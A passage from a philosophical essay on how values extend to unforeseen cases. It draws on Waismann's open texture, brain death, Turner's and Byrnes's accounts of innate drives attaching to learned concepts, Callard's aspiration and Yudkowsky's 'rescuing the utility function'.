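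The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that nearly all our words for things in the world leave some cases undecided. In a 1945 paper, he imagined checking that there is a cat next door by looking at it, patting it and making it purr. If the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, people would not know whether to call it a cat. He called this feature of words *open texture*. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, mentions two more of his examples, a friend who disappears and gold that gives off radiation. As Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, Waismann's reason was that nobody can foresee every situation, so no set of rules can cover them all. According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. For example, a club could make "tall" precise by setting a height, but that wouldn't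 settle whether a member who changed height every hour was tall.

One could object that people may simply not know whether the giant animal is a cat. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann along these lines, for failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about what people can find out. A follower of Putnam could say that the animal is a cat if it has the same inner nature as other cats, which a biologist might be able to determine. This is a good answer for cats and gold, but it doesn't help the jade collector, who already knows all the chemistry.

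The same thing can happen to values that matter much more than a taste for jade. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person whose brain had completely stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep the heart beating. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating patients on ventilators as dead if their brains had permanently stopped working. Gandhi, who died in 1948, had a horror of killing that may not have included any view about whether a doctor who switches off such a machine kills someone. Some philosophers think there is a fact about when a human being dies, and that this fact would determine whether his horror of killing covers switching off the machine. Others who know just as much about the brain disagree with them about what that fact is, which suggests that more biology will not settle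 the matter.

A person can value something they could not have described, provided the world contains one definite thing for the value to be about. If it does not, they have to decide what the value applies to. This is a problem for Taylor's critics, because the cases that most interest her, such as what to build out of the stars, seem likely to require such a decision.

### How innate drives attach to learned ideas

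People can care about their family and fear death without reflecting on either. But it is hard to see how they could be born with these values, since babies have no concept of family or death. AI safety researcher Alex Turner compares this with an engineering problem in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He imagines someone who wants to build an AI system that values trees. The designer might plan to write a program that counts the trees in the system's model of the world. But nobody can write that program before training, because nobody yet knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form or how the network will encode it.

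The same problem limits what genes can build into a brain. A child has to learn what death is, and the idea probably doesn't form in the same place in every brain, so genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. They can build circuits that respond to the senses, such as one that reacts to cute faces, because the nerves from the eye arrive in predictable places.

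Turner disputes the suggestion that learned ideas form in predictable positions relative to one another, with the idea of a person always a certain distance from the areas that detect shapes. He says the brains of people who are blind from birth have a very different layout. A circuit wired to detect the idea of a person in the usual place would miss it in them, so it can't explain why they care about other people. He put the chance that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

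People who never reflect still care about their families, so their values are not limited to innate features such as cute faces and loud noises. Something other than reflection must therefore connect innate drives to learned ideas. This gives a reason to question Taylor's view, which doubts that the older machinery in the brain could have preferences about anything that takes thought to represent.

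In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, suggests how this might work. He divides the brain into an older part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate reactions, and a part that learns its picture of the world from scratch. Between them, *predictors* estimate from a person's current thoughts how strongly the older part will react, and adjust whenever they are wrong.

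One of his examples is a small child who is frightened of strangers. Suppose fear runs from 0 to 10, and that each experience moves the child's prediction halfway towards what she actually feels:

| What happens | Fear predicted | Fear felt | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strange woman comes close | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| The woman brings out a new toy | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| They play together | 2 | 0 | 1 |

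The child's innate reaction stays the same throughout. She is frightened of an adult unless her predictors indicate that the adult is safe. But without reflecting on anything, she has become comfortable with a particular woman, whom no gene could have described.

Byrnes offers sketches like this to show what kind of circuit to look for, without claiming they are correct in detail. If the general idea is right, unreflective values can respond not only to innate features, but some limit remains. Byrnes also discusses goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a boot. He suggests that the predictor stops adjusting after that period, so the attachment lasts whatever the boot turns out to be like. A gosling that has fixed on one boot would presumably follow an identical one just as readily. Experience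 has added to the features the gosling responds to, but the gosling still can't respond to a difference it doesn't register.

Thinking can use the same machinery. People who have learned to cringe when something is about to hit them in the stomach also cringe a little when they see it happen to somebody else. Byrnes thinks this is because the two thoughts partly overlap, so the second sets off a weaker version of the same reaction. Similarly, when Gandhi thinks about who will die if a distant hospital closes, he may have some of the thoughts he would have at the sight of a body, and feel some of the same horror. His innate reaction doesn't require any idea of a hospital. This answers Taylor's question about how old machinery could respond to things that only thought can represent, although it responds only if Gandhi thinks about them.

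An obvious difficulty for Byrnes's account is that people often see others get hurt without feeling pain themselves, so the predictor should eventually learn not to react. Byrnes accepts that his account has problems but thinks they can be solved.

A critic of Turner argued that genes do have access to many learned ideas, because newer parts of the brain learn to predict what the older parts will do. As evidence, the critic noted that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can make someone afraid. Turner granted that genes might have more access than he had supposed, but asked for evidence that this access extended to abstract ideas. The fear of an imagined attacker doesn't settle this, since it could come from a predictor that learned the connection during the person's life.

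Even if drives attach to new ideas, they may not determine what a person ends up valuing. One reader, replying to *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner and Pope's work, guessed that describing our innate reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that learned values match innate rewards only approximately, and can differ from them in new situations. Experience usually corrects the difference, but people can prevent this, as when someone avoids an addictive drug and so never receives the reward that would have made them want it.

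This is a problem for anyone who argues that values are stable. Innate reactions may stay the same for life, but fairly few things trigger them directly. Learned values cover much more, but most of them can change with further learning. Some human attachments may be both learned and permanent, like a gosling's love for a boot, but they are attachments to things the person has already encountered, and nobody has lived among computers made from stars.

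### What a cleverer rabbit would want

We could also extend the rabbit's value by asking what the rabbit would want if it were intelligent enough to understand the question. Suppose Land's pill works on rabbits, and after taking it the rabbit learns about stars and computers and decides that the galaxy should contain as many meadows as possible. If it had learned different things, it might have decided to protect every animal that others hunt, or to fill the galaxy with quiet, dark places. Each of these aims has some connection with what rabbits like. But the ordinary rabbit has no attitude that makes one of them the right way to extend its value, so it is doubtful that it already had the clever rabbit's preference.

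This sort of claim is easier to make about a person. Suppose a woman has never thought about brain death but would reach the same view of it however she carefully thought it through. It seems fair to say that her values already favour that view. But we know what they favour only by asking what she would conclude if she thought about the matter. This accepts Taylor's claim that thinking extends values, and adds that thinking she could do but hasn't done also counts. The conclusion she would reach also won't help her if she has to vote on a brain death law tomorrow and refuses to think about the issue.

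People who want to keep thinking from changing their values have a particular reason not to argue that a person's values already include whatever she would conclude after reflection. If that is true, and reflection would make the altruist an egoist, then she already has an egoist's values and has no altruistic values to protect.

### Working towards a value

People sometimes try to acquire values they don't yet have. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration* in her 2018 book of that name. One of her examples is a student who takes a class in order to learn to appreciate classical music. Most of it still bores her, and she knows she can't yet hear what is good about it.

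The student's present values don't fully explain what she is doing. If she wanted only to pass the course, she could stop paying attention once she knew enough for the exam. If she wanted only to impress her friends, she could learn what to say about Beethoven. Callard thinks the student is acting on a reason she only partly understands and expects to understand better as she improves. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*, because they anticipate a value the person has yet to acquire.

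A follower of Hume would try to explain this by an ordinary desire, perhaps the student's wish to have whatever her music-loving friends have. She could wish for that without being able to describe it, just as people in 1750 could want water without knowing it was H2O. But this wish doesn't seem to explain everything, because she is also prepared to find that her friends have poor taste. If Callard is right, people can aim at a value before they can represent what is good about it.

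Aspiration shows that people can pursue things they don't yet understand, but it doesn't show that a value can extend far without thinking. A student who wants to learn to appreciate music has to listen to the same pieces many times, compare performances and work out what she missed. Until she has done so, she can't prefer a subtle performance to a dull one for the right reason, although she already wants to be able to.

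Callard's student is also in a better position than Gandhi, who has to accept the pill's whole change at once. After a few weeks she can tell whether the class seems worthwhile, and she can drop it if it does not. Her judgment will have changed a little by then, so this is not a perfect safeguard, but each step gives her some evidence about the next.

### Rescuing a value when the world turns out to be different

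Scientific discoveries sometimes force people to extend their values, whether or not they want to. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky recommends that, by default, such discoveries not change what people care about. In his view, if one thing turns out to consist of another, people should feel about the second as they felt about the first.

Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, and who want the world to be warm rather than just to feel warm themselves. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When these people picture particles bumping into one another, they feel no pleasant warmth. They could decide that the universe contains no real heat and despair, or they could accept that the moving particles *are* heat and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky suggests that they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think about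 fast-moving particles, so that their feelings come to fit what they know.

This resembles Putnam's view of water, since these people valued heat all along and heat was always the motion of particles. But Yudkowsky is recommending a way to feel, and he doesn't base the recommendation on a theory of reference. He says that emotions attach automatically only to the picture of the world people are born with, and that attaching them to anything in physics takes further work. This is very close to Taylor's fourth step.

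Yudkowsky also accepts that consistency doesn't require anyone to rescue a value. A person who stops caring about warmth has resolved the conflict, and so has a person who comes to value moving particles, and neither would want to become the other. He can only appeal to what seems sensible when addressing someone still undecided. One test is to ask what that person would value if they had grown up knowing about particles and nobody had suggested that this was a reason to panic. The test works well for socks, since people learn early that a sock is just thread and don't mind, but less well for brain death, because people who have known about ventilators all their lives still disagree about it.

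Some rescues are less straightforward. People who had valued the heat of chillies and the heat of a fire as one thing would find that the two have little in common physically. They could go on valuing both, or decide that one of them had never deserved it. People may also have based their values on a mistaken theory. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. A man who had decided that this fluid made warmth good could look for the nearest thing to it, such as electricity. Yudkowsky thinks the man would do better to go back to the feelings about warmth that he had before he heard of caloric, and work out how they apply without it. Yudkowsky gives similar advice to people who based their morality on God's commands and then stopped believing in God.

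Returning to earlier feelings can lose something, however. Yudkowsky notes that the belief that God created all souls equal helped turn people against slavery, and that babies are not born thinking that every intelligent being has rights. A woman who lost her faith and returned to the feelings she had as a small child might lose her concern for strangers too. She could instead keep that concern and give up only the belief that first led her to it. Yudkowsky gives no general rule for which moral theories to keep in such cases, so she would have to consider whether this one is still worth having.
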